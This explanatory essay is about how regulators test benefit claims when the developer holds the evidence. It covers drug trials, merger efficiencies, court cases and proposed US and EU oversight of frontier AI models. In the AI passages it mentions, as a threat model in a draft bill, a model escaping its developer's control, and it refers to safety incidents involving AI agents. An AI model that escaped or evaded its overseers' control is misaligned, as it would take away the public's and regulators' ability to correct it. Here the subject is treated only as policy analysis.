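# How regulators should test the benefits a developer claims when the developer holds the evidence

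## What a benefit claim is and who decides on it

A benefit claim is a firm's statement that approving its product will make someone other than the firm better off. Regulators consider such claims when they decide whether a product can go on sale or stay on sale. Drugs are the familiar case, but firms also make benefit claims for pesticides, some tobacco products and mergers between large companies. The firm usually holds most of the evidence for its claim, but the regulator still has to reach a decision.

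A company wants to sell a new migraine drug. It designed the trials, paid the clinics, chose which patients could enrol and which older pill to compare against, and had its own statisticians analyse the results. It now tells the drug agency that patients will have fewer migraines. The agency has never given the drug to anyone, and nearly everything its staff know about it comes from what the company submitted. The company knows the most about the drug and will earn a great deal of money if the agency approves it.

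A developer's evidence can mislead a regulator even if nobody lies. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each trial of it has a one-in-twenty chance of looking like a success by luck. A company that runs ten trials then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one "success". If the agency sees only that trial, the drug will appear to work, even though all ten results together would look like chance. The agency won't know about the other nine unless someone tells it. In a subtler case, for example, the company never runs the one trial that might show the product in a bad light, so there is no hidden document to find.

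The agency could run its own trials, but trials are expensive and the firm stands to profit, so drug agencies mostly let the firm produce the evidence and then try to police it. This spares taxpayers the cost, but the firm still knows more about the drug than the agency does.

### Why regulators ask about benefits at all

For low-risk products, regulators more or less ignore benefits, set a ceiling on harm and allow everything below it. A company can sell a new flavour of crisps without proving that it benefits anyone. This approach doesn't work for products that do harm even when they work as intended. Chemotherapy is toxic, and an agency that looked only at the toxicity would ban it. Doctors still use it because it also keeps some patients alive. Since the benefit justifies the risk, the agency has to know whether the benefit is real and how large it is.

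A claim of benefit ("this drug prevents migraines") is different from a claim of low risk ("this drug rarely damages the liver"), and evidence for one may be almost no evidence for the other. A sugar pill would pass any test of low risk, but passing wouldn't show that it prevents migraines. A regulator often needs both claims because it has to weigh the benefit against the risk. A small chance of liver damage may be acceptable in a drug that prevents strokes and plainly unacceptable in one that shortens a cold by half a day.

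Benefit claims are easy to confuse with risk claims when the benefit is less harm. A tobacco company that says its new product is less toxic than cigarettes is making a claim about risk. Whether anyone benefits depends on who uses the product. Smokers who switch to it may gain, while teenagers who would otherwise never have used nicotine lose, though the product's toxicity is the same in both cases. Similarly, the claim that an AI model will help defenders fix software flaws before attackers find them is a benefit claim, though it sounds like a claim about the model's safety. The benefit depends on what defenders and attackers would have done without the model.

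### The basic terms

"The firm has to prove it" can mean two things. The *burden of production* is the duty to put evidence forward. A drug company that files no trial results, for example, gets no review. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so doubt counts against whoever bears it. If the company bears it and the agency reads every trial but still can't tell whether the drug works, the company loses. These burdens can fall on different parties, which matters a lot when the firm holds the evidence. A law might require a firm to hand over its files but leave the regulator to show that the product is bad, in which case the firm benefits if the files are unclear.

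The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before the decision-maker accepts a claim. One agency might require two separate trials with consistent results, while another might accept one. The *default outcome* is what happens to the product if nobody proves anything. A new drug is kept off the market, while a new novel goes on sale. The firm has to hurry if the default is refusal, because every week without evidence costs it money, but it can take its time if the default is release.

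The *baseline* is what would happen without the approval. Say that patients on the new drug have four fewer migraine days a month, and that the older pill they would otherwise take gives them three fewer. The baseline is three, and the new drug adds one. That one day is the *attributable benefit*, the part that would not occur without the approval. (The company's brochure will probably mention the four.)

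Regulators can make two kinds of error. A *false approval* lets through a product that lacks the claimed benefit, such as a migraine drug that does nothing. A *false refusal* keeps out a product that has the benefit, such as a migraine drug that works but whose trials were too small to show it. For the same evidence, a stricter standard leads to fewer false approvals but more false refusals. Better evidence can reduce both, so it is worth working to get and check it before arguing about how strict to be. The firm has more reason to avoid a false refusal, because it would lose the product, whereas much of the harm from a false approval falls on patients.

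### Who decides on frontier AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a general licensing law in force, which would require developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. Officials in both places can still delay or stop a model.

The American arrangement is based on *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order requires agencies to build a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.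 This period does not necessarily fall just before public release.

All of this is formally voluntary. The order rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the review has gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the time is too short to find the risks.

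The criteria are not public. The administration met its own 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). They were still undisclosed on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that outsiders cannot check who qualifies as a trusted partner. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that the order leaves open when the 30 days begin, what would justify extending them and what happens when they run out.

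The government lacks the developer's evidence about the model, and the developer hasn't seen the standard the government will apply. The developer will therefore find it hard to assemble evidence to meet that standard.

How voluntary the arrangement is in practice is disputed. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay by a former White House staffer, calls it a de facto involuntary licensing regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. The essay states that it does not represent the views of OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the question. But the description doesn't come only from people who want faster releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) welcomes stricter legislation and says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The government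 also has powers outside the order. De Mooy reports a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order. Release is the default outcome on paper, but a developer with a very capable model would be unwise to rely on it.

Congress may change this but has not yet. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that the federal proposals for mandatory evaluations and audits have not become law, and on 4 December the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that there was still no clear consensus on what a final bill would contain. In September the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with Trump on safety controls, which is also voluntary. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have agreed to hire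 external auditors by the end of December. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can meet these disclosure duties without asking anyone for permission to release.

In Europe, the decision-maker is the European Commission, the EU's executive body, acting under the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but they do not have to wait for approval. The Commission's strongest power, which it can use after release, is to request under Article 93 of the Act that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

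*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can back its requests, and its powers to demand documents and test models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can instead offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

The burdens of proof are less clear than the fines. Before the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, Article 93 requires an evaluation to have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission must therefore do at least some of the persuading. For a recall, the article sets only the general condition that the step be "necessary and appropriate", and how much the Commission would have to show will remain unclear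 until it attempts one.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reported that a Commission spokesman said in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". By late November it had not done so and had only sent questions to providers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal batch to 24 August, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a further round to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

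Uuk also summarizes an open letter from several civil-society groups who want the Commission to go further. They complain, among other things, that the most demanding obligations in the EU rules rest on what providers declare about themselves and that the EU lacks the capacity to verify it, which is the same problem the drug agency has. Christoph likewise says that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small and that there are few independent evaluators to call on.

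With AI, more than with the migraine drug, the developer may lack some of the information too. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do. If she is right, a regulator who obtained all of the developer's documents would still be missing a good deal of information.

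Neither regime requires a developer to show that releasing a model would benefit anyone. The American order has agencies measure cyber capabilities, and Article 93 covers compliance and risk. Benefits appear in the order as assumptions. It gives strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure as a reason for giving trusted partners early access, but assigns nobody to prove that early access has this effect.

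A regulator who did want to test such a claim would have to do roughly the following, in this order:

1. Decide who must prove the benefit, and how strongly.
2. Make the firm state the claim in a form that evidence could contradict.
3. Obtain the evidence, including the results the firm would rather not show.
4. Have someone independent of the firm check it.
5. Weigh the benefit, with whatever uncertainty is left, against the risk.
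6. Refuse, approve, or approve on conditions that later evidence can trigger.

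## Who must prove the benefit, and how strongly

American law sets different default outcomes and standards of proof for different products, and it asks the least of advertisers.

### From a reasonable basis to controlled trials

A firm in the United States can run an advertisement without anyone's permission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, acts afterwards, if at all. But since 1972 the firm has needed evidence for its claims before the ad appears. The rule comes from a case about Pfizer's claim that a sunburn treatment would anaesthetize the nerves in sunburned skin. As the law firm Davis+Gilbert recounts, the FTC decided that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for claims of this kind. Without one, the ad breaks the law even if the claim is true, according to a law review article on the case, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*.

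A firm can be punished for a true claim if it had no evidence when it ran the ad. If truth were a complete defence, firms could advertise first and look for evidence only if the FTC asked for it, which it usually wouldn't. Under a later policy statement (FTC, 1984), studies done after the ad has run may persuade the FTC to drop a case or seek a narrower order, but they can't replace the evidence the firm should have had beforehand.

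The FTC weighs six factors when it decides how much evidence is reasonable: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount that experts in the field would expect. A firm can also raise the standard for itself by saying "tests prove" in an ad, because it must then have the tests. The FTC has generally required "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about health, safety or efficacy, and it applies this standard to homeopathic remedies as well as ordinary drugs.

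New drugs face a much stricter rule. From 1938, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe, but not that it worked. Its application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected, as FDA Law Blog explains. Congress changed both rules in 1962. After that, a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it, and the company had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug had the effect it claimed. The law defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, which in practice usually means trials that compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment.

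For decades the FDA normally wanted two such trials. Since 1997, Congress has allowed it to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", as the law firm Gibson Dunn points out in *One and Done*. This evidence can come from sources such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or data on related drugs. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced that one trial would now be the norm.

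Prasad and Makary concede that requiring two trials makes it less likely that an ineffective drug will pass by luck. If the company shows every trial it ran, a drug that does nothing has about a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. But they argue that companies now rarely test substances with no biological promise, and that a second trial doesn't help if both compare the drug with an outdated treatment. They would still ask for more when nobody is sure how a drug works, or when the trial measured a stand-in, such as a blood test, instead of how patients fared.

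The change may be smaller than it sounds. It appeared in what Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) calls an opinion piece. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication on drug safety, suggests that the change will matter less than the announcement implies. Single trials already supported most cancer drug approvals. The legal standard is still substantial evidence, but the FDA has changed what it will usually accept as meeting it.

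### What happened when firms had to prove old claims

The 1962 law also covered drugs already on sale, so the FDA had to find out whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked. It hired the National Academy of Sciences to make a first assessment of more than 3,400 of them. The FDA published its findings drug by drug, and a company whose product failed could ask for a hearing before losing its approval. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* describes the procedure.

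The FDA later summarized the results in answers to Congress, which are reproduced in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016). The FDA asked the companies for data to support more than 16,000 claimed uses of their products. By 1984 it had found about 2,225 products effective for at least one use and 1,051 ineffective, and had not yet decided on 167. Roughly a third of the products with a decision had therefore failed.

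The one-third figure probably understates the share of claims that failed, because a product with five claimed uses passed if even one of them held up. It may also overstate the share of drugs that didn't work, because the formal finding against a drug was that it lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. Some of these drugs certainly did nothing, but others may have worked and been too old or too unprofitable for anyone to pay for a trial. Once the burden of persuasion is on the firm, the regulator doesn't have to tell these two groups apart, so the count of "ineffective" drugs includes both.

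The review also took decades. The FDA issued one of its final decisions in May 2026, on pills that combined oestrogen and androgen for menopausal symptoms. According to Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years, FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026), the last company in the dispute withdrew its request for a hearing in August 2025. The FDA lets drugs stay on the market while their cases are open, and it still lists five open cases. A company in this position formally has to prove that its drug works, but it can keep selling the drug without that proof until the case closes.

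The decongestant phenylephrine, assessed in a separate review of non-prescription medicines, had a similar history. Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* describes how an expert panel examined fourteen studies of the oral form, most of them funded by the manufacturer. Only a few showed any benefit. The panel passed the drug anyway, and it stayed on sale for about 50 years before the FDA announced plans to revoke its approval in 2024.

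The European Union did something comparable with food. In a 2006 regulation, it banned health claims ("calcium keeps your bones strong") unless it had authorized them, and it asked member states to collect the claims companies were already making. They sent in about 44,000, which officials reduced to 4,637 by merging duplicates and near-duplicates. The European Food Safety Authority had assessed 2,758 of these by mid-2011, and in 2012 the European Commission authorized 222.

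Most of the 44,000 claims were repeats, so comparing the first number with the last, as people often do, wrongly suggests that only about one claim in 200 was any good. The food authority reported a favourable result for about one in five of the claims it assessed, and several of those were then merged into a single authorized claim. One in five is still a poor result, and much worse than the rate for the drugs. One likely reason is that submitting a claim cost a company almost nothing, so companies submitted everything. As with the drugs, a rejection often meant only that the evidence fell short. In many cases the company hadn't identified the ingredient precisely enough for anyone to test it, a common problem with probiotic bacteria. The Commission also put more than 1,500 claims about plant extracts on hold, and many of these stayed in use under transitional rules.

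### Who loses when doubt remains

Two court cases, one American and one European, show what happens when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, which the US Supreme Court decided in April 2025, was about flavoured e-cigarettes. Under a 2009 law, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product. The FDA must refuse if the company hasn't shown that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", and it has to consider both the smokers who might quit and the non-smokers who might start. Two small companies applied to sell nicotine liquids in fruit and dessert flavours. The FDA turned them down in 2021, reasoning roughly as follows:

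1. Sweet and fruity flavours attract young people far more than tobacco flavour does.
2. A tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette might help adult smokers just as much, with less risk to the young.
3. The companies therefore had to show that their flavours helped adult smokers quit or cut down more than tobacco flavour did, and by enough to outweigh the additional young users.
4. They had supplied no trial, no study that followed users over time and nothing else as reliable, so they had not shown it.

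The companies complained that the FDA had changed the rules after they applied. Its earlier guidance had suggested that they might not need long-term studies. A federal appeals court agreed with the companies in 2024, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The justices held that the FDA had never promised to accept weaker evidence, and that its demand for a comparison with tobacco-flavoured products was close enough to what it had told applicants before. However, the FDA had told companies that their marketing plans were important and then hadn't read these companies' plans. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the appeals court to reconsider whether that error had made any difference.

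The FDA could reject the liquids because the companies hadn't proved that the liquids would do more good than harm. It didn't have to prove the opposite, or say in advance exactly which study would satisfy it. That last point seems hard on small applicants, because a large tobacco company can run several kinds of study and see which one the agency accepts, but a small firm may have money for only one, or none.

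The European case, *Sweden v. Commission*, challenged an approval. The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, bars firms from using certain very hazardous substances after a set date unless the Commission authorizes the use. A firm that can't show adequate control of the risk can get an authorization only if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. DCC Maastricht wanted to keep selling two lead chromate pigments, a yellow and a red, for paints and plastics. Both can cause cancer. The Commission authorized them in 2016, and Sweden went to court, arguing that safer pigments were already available.

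The EU's General Court annulled the authorization in 2019. It said the applicant must prove that there is no suitable alternative, and the Commission must then check this itself, using whatever other information it has. If more than negligible doubt remains, the applicant has failed and the Commission must refuse. The Commission had tried to deal with its doubts by allowing the pigments only where users needed their performance and by requiring reports on possible alternatives. The court took these conditions as a sign that the Commission hadn't finished its examination, and held that conditions can't make up for missing proof. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, upheld the annulment in 2021.

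The argument about alternatives was about the baseline for measuring benefit. If another pigment does the job nearly as well, the benefit attributable to the lead pigment is small, even if the lead pigment is very useful. The case also shows a weakness in making the firm prove everything. DCC knew its own pigments well, but it knew less than its competitors did about the alternatives, and those competitors had no reason to help DCC show that their products were unsuitable.

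### Why firms should bear the burden, and what it costs

The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on the firm is that it can produce the evidence most cheaply and will profit if the regulator accepts its claim. For the same reason, merging companies generally have to prove the savings they say a merger will bring. The National Academies observe that drug law also rewards companies for supplying evidence, with patent extensions and periods without competition.

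Refusing approval by default also makes a company act on what it privately knows about its drug. Suppose a trial costs $100 million, within the range of $30 million to $150 million that Prasad and Makary give, and approval would be worth $1 billion. A company that thinks its drug has an 80% chance of passing expects to gain $800 million from the trial, before its cost, so it goes ahead. A company that knows its drug is useless has about a one in 40 chance of passing by luck. It expects to gain only $25 million, less than the trial costs, so it drops the drug without the FDA having to review it. If the FDA had to prove that drugs don't work, the second company would start selling its drug.

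By the same arithmetic, the burden also keeps out good products. A drug with an 80% chance of passing might earn the company only $100 million, perhaps because few people have the disease. The expected earnings are then $80 million and the trial costs $100 million, so nobody runs it, even if the drug would have saved lives. A small firm may be unable to raise the $100 million even when the trial is worth running. Cheaper trials would help with both problems, which is the strongest reason for asking for one trial instead of two.

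But requiring only one trial also makes it more tempting to gamble. At these prices, a company could profitably test a useless drug if approval were worth more than $4 billion, as it is for some drugs. With two trials, approval would have to be worth more than $160 billion. Prasad and Makary can answer that they also require confirmatory evidence, which should be hard to get for a useless drug. That is reasonable, but a lot then depends on how strict the FDA is about that evidence.

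The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate of the 1962 law's cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced each year without the law. His model predicted about 40, while the actual number was about 16. He found little benefit to offset this loss. According to the FDA-critical *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), he saw little evidence that the proportion of new drugs that were ineffective had fallen, and concluded that the market had already been punishing the sellers of useless drugs. He estimated that the net cost to patients was about the same as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

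The FDA's review of old drugs doesn't fit well with this conclusion. In the 1960s, companies were still selling about a thousand products without good evidence for any of their uses, so market pressure had not been enough to remove them. In a 1975 comment on Peltzman's paper, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins criticized him for inferring how good drugs were partly from the demand for them. A doctor will soon notice that a sleeping pill doesn't work, but is unlikely to notice whether a drug prevents a stroke in one patient out of fifty.

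The fall in new drugs is harder to explain away, but the law may not have caused all of it. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, though the decline was steeper in the United States. Some of the missing drugs were also no loss to patients. If a third of Peltzman's 40 drugs a year would have been useless, the number of useful new drugs fell from about 27 a year to 16 or fewer. This estimate is very rough because the FDA reviewed many products that weren't new chemicals. Still, it suggests that patients did lose some good drugs, as Peltzman argued, but that he overstated the loss.

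One reply to the complaint about costs is that the standard of proof can rise with the harm a false claim would do. The FTC's six factors already work this way, so a firm that says its soap smells fresher needs much less evidence than one that says its pills lower blood pressure. A small firm with a harmless product can then afford to prove its claim, and the regulator can require expensive evidence only for products that could hurt many people.

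This works well when the harm is small or the evidence is cheap. It gives less guidance when a false claim would be disastrous and good evidence would be very expensive, because the potential harm is a reason for a higher standard and the expense is a reason for a lower one. The regulator must also estimate the harm before it has seen most of the evidence, and the firm often has the information needed to make that estimate.

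### Who would have to persuade whom about AI

Members of Congress and at least one developer have proposed rules that would give the US government formal power over frontier models. The proposals differ considerably on the burden of proof.

| Proposal | If nobody proves anything | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer can release the model | The Commerce Department must convince a judge that the model poses an imminent, very large risk |
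| FRONTIER Act | The developer can release the model | The Commerce Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The developer can release the model | The government must judge the model unsafe, and the developer can challenge this in court |
| S. 2938 | The developer can't deploy the model without joining a federal testing programme | The developer must hand over information |
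| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development stops until a new agency has rules | The new agency would settle this |
| National AI Charter Act | A high-risk system stays unreleased | The developer must demonstrate safety in government tests |

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would require the most of the government before it could block a model. Its draft bill is private, but the press has described it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Even after finding such a risk, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to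 suspend the model, and no other agency could step in, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

The draft does put much of the burden of producing evidence on developers. They would have to test their models, publish reports and let in outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk of the listed kinds. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the developer could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But if the evaluators are unsure, the model goes on sale, whereas the same uncertainty in the lead pigment case would have meant refusal.

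Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the bill's threshold, and that AI-powered fraud wouldn't count. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom CNA quotes, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has said that government should be able to block dangerous models. It also has its own reasons for wanting a judge involved, after the shutdown of its models in June.

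The FRONTIER Act, which has support from both parties in the House, would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order without going to a judge first, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that also lets the government act first and leaves it to the developer to sue. The delay then hurts the developer, because its model will probably be off the market during the case, whereas the model would stay available if the government had to win in court before blocking it.

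S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, separates the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. It sets a strict burden of production, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for a developer that deploys an advanced system without meeting its duties under a federal evaluation programme. But the ban on deployment depends on whether the developer has cooperated, not on how well the model did in the tests.

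Under the other two proposals, refusal is the default. One is Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, which is a framework and not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, with reapproval every ten years, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. High-risk systems would also need separate approval before release. The plan doesn't yet define an "AI company", so it is hard to say how many small firms would have to meet these requirements.

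Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar as in effect a permit system. The sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is less specific. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new agency has "clear rules and model review processes", which leaves the agency to decide what a developer would have to prove. It would also ban superintelligence outright, regardless of what a developer could prove.

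In the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders argues for the ban partly on the grounds that the heads of the AI companies admit they don't fully understand the technology. If that is true, it weakens one argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, because they may be unable to produce the evidence however much they spend. The other argument still holds, because they would be the ones to profit from a release. Refusing release until the benefit is proven might then keep models off the market for a long time.

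Opponents see this as false refusal on a huge scale. Daniel Castro, president of a technology policy think tank, argues in ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. These claims may well be true, but none of the six proposals would make a developer prove them. Even the charter plan would test only whether a high-risk system is safe.

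## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

"This merger will make health insurance more affordable" can't fail any test, because the firm hasn't said who will find it more affordable, or than what. If premiums rise afterwards, the firm can reply that they would otherwise have risen more. To get a claim that evidence could contradict, a regulator needs six answers from the firm:

1. Who benefits?
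2. Which outcome improves?
3. By how much?
4. By when?
5. Compared with what baseline?
6. How much of the improvement depends on this approval?

For the migraine drug, the answers might be that within three months of starting it, adults with frequent migraines will have at least one fewer migraine day a month than they would on the older pill, and that a higher dose of the older pill wouldn't give them the same relief. A trial could show that this is false.

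The last two answers are the hardest to get right because they describe what would happen without the approval, which nobody can observe if the regulator approves. Merger control is a good example of how regulators handle this problem, because competition authorities have spent decades writing down what a firm must show.

### The conditions for merger benefits

When two competitors merge, their customers lose a choice and may pay more. The firms often respond that the merger will lower their costs or improve their products. Competition authorities call these gains *efficiencies* and count them only if they meet certain conditions.

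The American conditions are in guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2023 and kept, under new leadership, in February 2025. The EU's guidelines, from 2004 and 2008, were still in force in early December 2026 but will probably be replaced soon. The European Commission published a draft replacement on 30 April, and The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China* reported in December that the Commission would adopt the new text within days. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Draft of the New EU Merger Guidelines*, the Commission has said it may already apply the draft's approach in suitable cases. The conditions are much the same in all these texts.

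**The benefit must be verifiable.** The American agencies want reliable methods and evidence that doesn't depend on the firms' own subjective predictions. Wolters Kluwer's *Efficiencies in the Draft EU Merger Guidelines* explains that under the EU draft, firms should put a number on the benefit where they reasonably can, and otherwise describe its nature and rough size. The draft treats documents from before the deal as the most persuasive. Wolters Kluwer objects that a study isn't worse because an economist wrote it during the review, and that firms may need new studies to answer the Commission's concerns. That's fair, but at least nobody wrote the older documents to persuade the regulator. (Somebody may have written them to persuade the board, so they can be too rosy as well.)

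**The benefit must be specific to the merger**, which is another way of saying it must be attributable. Under the EU draft, firms must show that they couldn't achieve a similar benefit through a less harmful arrangement, such as licensing a patent or doing research together. The alternative must be realistic, so the Commission can't reject a claim by pointing to an ideal contract that nobody would sign. But firms can't dismiss an alternative just because the merger would be more profitable.

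**Customers must receive the benefit.** If a merger cuts the cost of a product by $10 and the price stays the same, only the owners gain. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* says that the Commission has historically wanted it to be "very likely" that firms would pass savings on. The benefit must also reach the same customers that the merger would harm. The draft guidelines recognize benefits such as lower pollution and more secure supply, but only to the extent that the harmed customers share in them and are fully compensated. Mondaq's *Green Shoots?* points out that this excludes benefits to everyone else, however large. If a merger raised the price of aluminium but gave a million people near the smelters cleaner air, their cleaner air would count only if they also bought the aluminium. People can reasonably disagree with that rule, but a regulator needs some rule about whose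 benefits count before it can add them up.

**The benefit must be large enough to offset the harm.** If the loss of competition would raise prices by 5%, the savings must lower them by at least as much. The EU draft gives less weight to benefits that are distant or uncertain, especially when the harm is immediate. It also says that the more market power the merged firm has, the less likely a cost saving is to protect its customers.

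Copenhagen Economics (2026), a consultancy, reports that efficiencies have rarely been decisive in getting an EU merger approved. This could mean that most claims were weak or that the test is too hard. ERT (2026), a lobby group for large European companies, leans towards the second explanation. It says that the Commission devised the test itself, and that the legislators who invited efficiency claims didn't want to demand excessive evidence. Wolters Kluwer adds that firms must quantify benefits where possible, while the Commission doesn't have to quantify harm in the same way. The Commission answers that the firms usually hold the facts about the benefits, but Wolters Kluwer replies that the firms also hold many of the facts about the harms.

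Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, has the opposite worry. He told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Business Times, that consultancies will send "endless submissions" about benefits under the new guidelines and overwhelm regulators. If he is right, the conditions will become more useful, because an official who sees that a 300-page study counts gains that would happen anyway can reject it without checking the rest of its arithmetic.

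### What was wrong with Anthem's $2.4 billion

In 2015, the American health insurer Anthem agreed to buy its rival Cigna for about $54 billion. They were two of only four insurers competing for very large employers with staff in many states. The Justice Department sued to stop the merger, and Anthem defended it by claiming about $2.4 billion in medical savings.

Most of these employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer to run the plan and negotiate with doctors and hospitals. Anthem had generally negotiated lower rates than Cigna. It argued that the merger would bring those rates to Cigna's customers, who would then pay less for the same care. A trial judge blocked the merger in February 2017, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld her decision two to one that April. The table shows roughly how the claim failed.

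| Part of Anthem's claim | Condition it failed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna's customers would switch to Anthem plans with lower rates | Specific to the merger | They could already buy an Anthem plan |
| Anthem would extend its existing rates to Cigna plans, or negotiate new ones | Verifiable | Doctors and hospitals might resist or offer less in return |
| Employers would receive the savings | Passed on to customers | Anthem had considered ways to keep some of the money |
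| The savings would make up for the loss of Cigna as a competitor | Large enough | The market was so concentrated that the savings had to be extraordinary, and Anthem hadn't shown that they were |

Anthem's best reply was that the merger would create something new, because nobody could yet buy Cigna's service at Anthem's rates. But Cigna worked closely with doctors to keep patients healthy, and some of its higher payments went towards that work. If Anthem cut the payments, the doctors might do less of it. Judge Patricia Millett wrote in a concurring opinion that paying less to get less is not an efficiency. Cigna's own executives also gave testimony that undermined Anthem's projections.

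Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the appeals court, dissented. He thought the evidence for the savings was strong and employers would get them because they paid the bills. He would have sent the case back to determine whether the lower rates would come from unlawful buying power over doctors and hospitals. He has a good point about the third row of the table, because lower rates would reach these employers automatically unless Anthem raised its fees. He is less convincing on whether doctors would have accepted the lower rates and carried on as before.

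Kavanaugh probably had the stronger argument about whether employers would receive the savings. But Anthem had to meet all four conditions, and a precise figure such as $2.4 billion gives only the size of the savings.

### Choosing the baseline

Firms often compare the period after a product arrived with the period before it. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, explain how this can mislead when things were already improving. Suppose a hospital starts using an AI tool to plan patients' care after they go home. In the three years before, 20, then 19, then 18 of every 100 patients had to come back within a month. In the year after, 17.5 did. Here are three ways to work out the benefit:

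- The average before the tool was 19, so the tool prevented 1.5 returns per 100 patients.
- The rate was falling by one a year and would have reached 17, so the tool caused 0.5 extra returns.
- At similar hospitals without the tool, the rate fell from 18 to 17.8 in the same year. This hospital's rate fell by 0.5, so the tool prevented 0.3.

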